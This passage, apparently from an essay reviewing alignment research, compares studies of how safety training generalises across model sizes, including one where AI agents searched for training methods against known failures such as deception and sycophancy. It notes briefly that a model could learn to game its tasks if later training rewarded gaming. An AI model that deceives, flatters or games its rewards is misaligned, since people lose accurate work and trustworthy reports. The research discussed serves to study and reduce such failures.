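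These accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found training that carried over unusually well, and their near-copies are an example of training that did not. They experimented on small and mid-sized models, and have no systematic evidence on how the methods work as models grow. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some encouraging evidence. In that study, AI agents searched for training methods that improved several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. For ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, the best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But these results are still about known failures, whereas Lindsey is concerned with how models behave in situations that nobody has thought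 to test.

Written principles also do not remove the need for a good reward. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to game its tasks if later training rewarded gaming. They conclude that developers must also find ways to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.
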